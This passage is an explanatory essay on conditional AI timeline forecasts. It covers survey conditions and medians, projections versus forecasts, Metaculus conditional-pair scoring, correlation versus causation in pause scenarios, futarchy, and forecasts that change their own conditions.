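Giving several dates also prevents the common mistake of reading a median as the date researchers expect. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising a survey of AI researchers with two points, a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance that it does by 2103. A median alone leaves out the 55-year range between those dates.

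### The conditions that forecasters use

The best-known recent forecasts have very different conditions:

| Forecast | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Development goes "as fast as is technically feasible" | Automated Coder: medians from November 2027 to January 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | "No substantial deliberate slowdown" | Superhuman AI Researcher: probably 2027 |
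| Sandkühler and colleagues, 2023 survey | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | Machines better and cheaper at every task: median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI arrives before 2100 | AGI: median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

The AI Futures Project's two wordings exclude different events. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in November, it broke the August condition because it was no longer going as fast as was technically feasible, but few people would call six weeks a substantial slowdown. A recession that left AI companies short of money would also break the August condition, read literally, but not the November one, because nobody would have chosen to slow down. The November wording is easier to check because people can see whether a slowdown took place, even if they disagree about whether it was "substantial",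 whereas nobody can observe how fast development could have gone.

In the researcher survey, Sandkühler and colleagues asked two similar questions but attached the condition to only one. They told 1,714 researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2047. Another 774 researchers, who were not given that instruction, estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their median was 2116.

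Fear of disruption can't easily explain a gap that large. The first group gave a 50% chance by 2047 if nothing disrupted science. The second group gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116, which implies roughly 15% by 2047. If disruption were the only difference, researchers would have to put the chance of avoiding it until 2047 at 30% or less, and probably few were that pessimistic. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including that the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

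The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first format produced a median wait of 34 years and the second 17 years. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

#### Medians that assume arrival this century

The Forecasting Research Institute first asked for the probability that AGI would arrive before 2100, and then for the date if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival. Assuming arrival, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. To get an overall probability, multiply the two answers:

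P(AGI by 2050) = P(by 2050 | before 2100) × P(before 2100) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The formula has no second term for the case where the condition fails, because AGI can't arrive by 2050 in a future where it doesn't arrive before 2100. The same calculation works for the other dates:

| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
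| End of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, around 2057, so the conditional median is about seven years earlier than the overall median. These figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't give exactly the median of the experts' individual products. But it would still be wrong to report that experts expect AGI by 2050, because their answers imply that AGI will more likely than not arrive after 2050 or never.

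The superforecasters' median of 2047 assumes arrival this century, to which they gave an 80% chance, so it means a 40% chance by that year. The AI researchers' median, also 2047, means a 50% chance by then if nothing disrupts science. To convert that into an overall probability, we would also need the chance of disruption and the chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 despite it. The institute's condition already allows for wars, pauses and recessions, since a panelist who expects one can give a later date.

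### Projections and forecasts

Demographers distinguish between a projection, which is what would follow from stated assumptions, and a forecast, which is what will probably happen. Britain's statistics office, the ONS, projects that England's population will grow by 2.9% in the ten years to mid-2034, but says its projections "are not forecasts". It bases its assumptions about births, deaths and migration on observed trends and doesn't directly account for changes in policy. An AI forecast that extends a trend without estimating whether the trend will last is a projection in this sense.

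The Institute for Family Studies' *The ONS is too optimistic about the UK's demographic prospects* (2025) calls the distinction between projections and forecasts "a distinction without difference" and argues that unfounded assumptions had made the projected growth too high. The distinction is real, but the criticism is partly fair. Officials use the projections for national planning, which makes sense only if the assumptions are reasonably likely. In its next projections, the ONS assumed lower fertility and lower long-term migration. A projection can follow correctly from its assumptions and still mislead people if the assumptions are poor. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Forecasts and projections* therefore advises anyone quoting such a figure to make clear whether it is a forecast or a projection and what it assumes.

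Climate scientists have argued over whether scenarios need probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century and didn't say which were more likely. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, argued that scientists should research all potential outcomes and not guess which is most likely. Their opponents replied that policymakers can't manage a risk without knowing how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is.

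Which side is right depends partly on whether the reader controls the condition. Governments negotiating a limit on emissions need to know what would follow from each choice, and a probability for their own decision wouldn't help them. But a city deciding how high to build a sea wall can't control world emissions, so it needs to know how likely each scenario is. Similarly, a government considering a pause in AI development needs one forecast with the pause and one without it, while a student choosing a career needs the probability that a pause will happen.

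*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, mostly favours scenarios over probabilities. It points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Often a rough probability is enough. For example, a $1 billion programme that would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth its cost at any probability above 5%, so people who put the chance at 15% and at 60% should both support it. But someone still has to rule out a chance as low as 1%, so planners can't do without probabilities altogether.

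### How platforms score conditional questions

The forecasting site Metaculus builds a conditional forecast from two ordinary yes-or-no questions, a "parent" for the condition and a "child" for the outcome (*Introducing Conditional Pairs*, 2023). Forecasters give one probability for the child if the parent resolves yes and another if it resolves no. Metaculus scores only the forecast that matches how the parent resolved and annuls the other.

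In Metaculus's own example, forecasters put the chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it didn't. If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value does drop below $1 trillion, Metaculus scores only the 44% forecast. Under the Brier score, a common rule that squares the gap between the forecast and the result, that forecast would score (1 − 0.44)², or about 0.31, where the result counts as 1 because the drop happened and a perfect score is zero.

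So a forecaster can say almost anything about what would happen under an unlikely condition. If the trend in the rewritten Amodei forecast broke in 2027, nobody could score the 95%. But the forecaster also gave the condition a 60% chance, which would earn a poor score of 0.36, and people could still score the 15% for AGI if the trend broke. This is the main practical reason to publish all three numbers.

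A yes-or-no question about AGI by 2030 also leaves out most of what a forecaster knows about dates. Metaculus has since added questions that let forecasters give a full probability distribution for each outcome of the condition, which suits arrival dates better.

Questions can also fail because of their wording. Metaculus compares the rules for resolving a question to a legal contract, and wants readers to be able to agree on the answer before and after the event. It annuls a question if one of its key assumptions turns out false, and resolves it as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened. If METR's tests became too easy to give a reliable time horizon, a question that relied on them could be annulled or resolved as ambiguous, and no forecaster would get a score.

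Forecasters can get feedback sooner by using conditions that will be settled within a few years. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters for predictions conditional on hypothetical results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median superforecaster gave 8%, rising to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

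Those two answers are consistent only if the superforecasters gave the condition no more than a 44% chance. At any higher probability, the 18% alone would contribute more than 8 percentage points to the overall figure. Someone who gives 8% and 18% but expects AI to outperform researchers at month-long projects has made inconsistent forecasts and should revise one of them.

### Why a conditional probability does not show causes

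AI's success at month-long projects would be a sign that progress was already fast, so the rise from 8% to 18% doesn't mean that the success itself would cause all of the extra acceleration. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, by the blogger Dynomight, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death only a little, if at all.

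Statisticians write P(A | B) for the probability of A when we observe B, and P(A | do(B)) for its probability when someone brings B about. With AI policy, the two can even point in opposite directions. Suppose AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly, and governments are more likely to pause it if it advances fast:

| | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pause | 60% | 10% |
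| AGI by 2035 with a pause | 60% | 10% |
| AGI by 2035 without a pause | 90% | 20% |

A pause makes AGI by 2035 less likely in both columns, and imposing one regardless of AI's progress would cut the chance from 55% to 35%. Yet the chance of AGI is 53% in the futures with a pause and 42% in those without one, because most pauses happen when AI is advancing fast. Reading these last two figures as effects of the policy would wrongly suggest that a pause brings AGI closer.

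A forecaster can reduce this problem by adding the common cause to the condition. For example, they could estimate the chance of AGI by 2035 with and without a pause in January 2028, given in both cases that models can complete month-long tasks by that date. Both forecasts would mostly concern futures where AI had advanced fast, so the gap between them would be closer to the pause's real effect. But this works only if the condition covers everything important that affects both the pause and AGI.

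#### Letting a market decide

Dynomight argues that using market forecasts to make the decision still gives misleading prices, though some people hope it would avoid the problem. In "futarchy", proposed by the economist Robin Hanson, traders bet on the outcome of each option. The decision-maker takes the option with the better forecast and refunds the bets on the others. Suppose traders can bet on two coins, and the market will toss only the coin with the higher price. One coin lands heads 60% of the time. The other has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. A trader should pay more for the second coin, even though it is slightly less likely to land heads, because if other traders discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

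One reader objected that the argument fails when the trader's own bid could decide which coin the market tosses. Hanson replied that prices settle on the conditional estimate that wins the most bets, and that decision-makers should use it too. His reply doesn't answer Dynomight's main point, because he didn't show that this estimate measures what the decision would cause.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. It describes a remedy in which every option has some chance of selection and payments are adjusted for that chance. An option with a 5% chance, for example, would pay twenty times as much when chosen. Forecasters then do best by being honest about every option. An AI company could use this method to choose between experiments, but no government would decide by lottery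 whether to pause AI.

### Forecasts that change their own condition

Publishing a forecast can affect whether its condition holds. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling at regular intervals. The industry began to plan around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match that pace. An early AGI forecast could work the same way by attracting investment and talent.

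Publishing a forecast could also help make its condition fail. Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down much, and they called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development. If governments and companies did as they asked, the condition would fail and nobody could score the forecast. The forecasters could then claim to have helped prevent a danger that critics said had never existed.

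One advantage of a conditional forecast is that it doesn't have to change when people react to it. Suppose an AI milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by a certain date without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. If publishing the forecast raises the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 30%, the overall probability falls from 55% to 45%, but the probability without a slowdown is still 60%.

Forecasters who publish an overall probability have to allow for its effect on readers. If the chance of a slowdown were always half of the published probability p, the forecast would be correct only if:

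p = 0.6 × (1 − p/2) + 0.1 × p/2

The solution is 48%, the forecast that would still be correct after publication. Publishing 60% would raise the chance of a slowdown to 30%, which would make the true probability 45%. In practice, nobody knows how strongly readers will respond, or whether an early date will encourage caution more than investment.

Forecasters can still make their forecasts checkable by predicting measurements that are due before any slowdown is likely. For example, if AI's contribution to the pace of progress keeps growing as it has since May 2026, AI will be speeding up progress about 3.5-fold by May 2027. If development slowed that summer, METR or another outside group could still compare the May figure with the forecast. A much lower figure would suggest that progress was already falling short of the forecast before anyone intervened.
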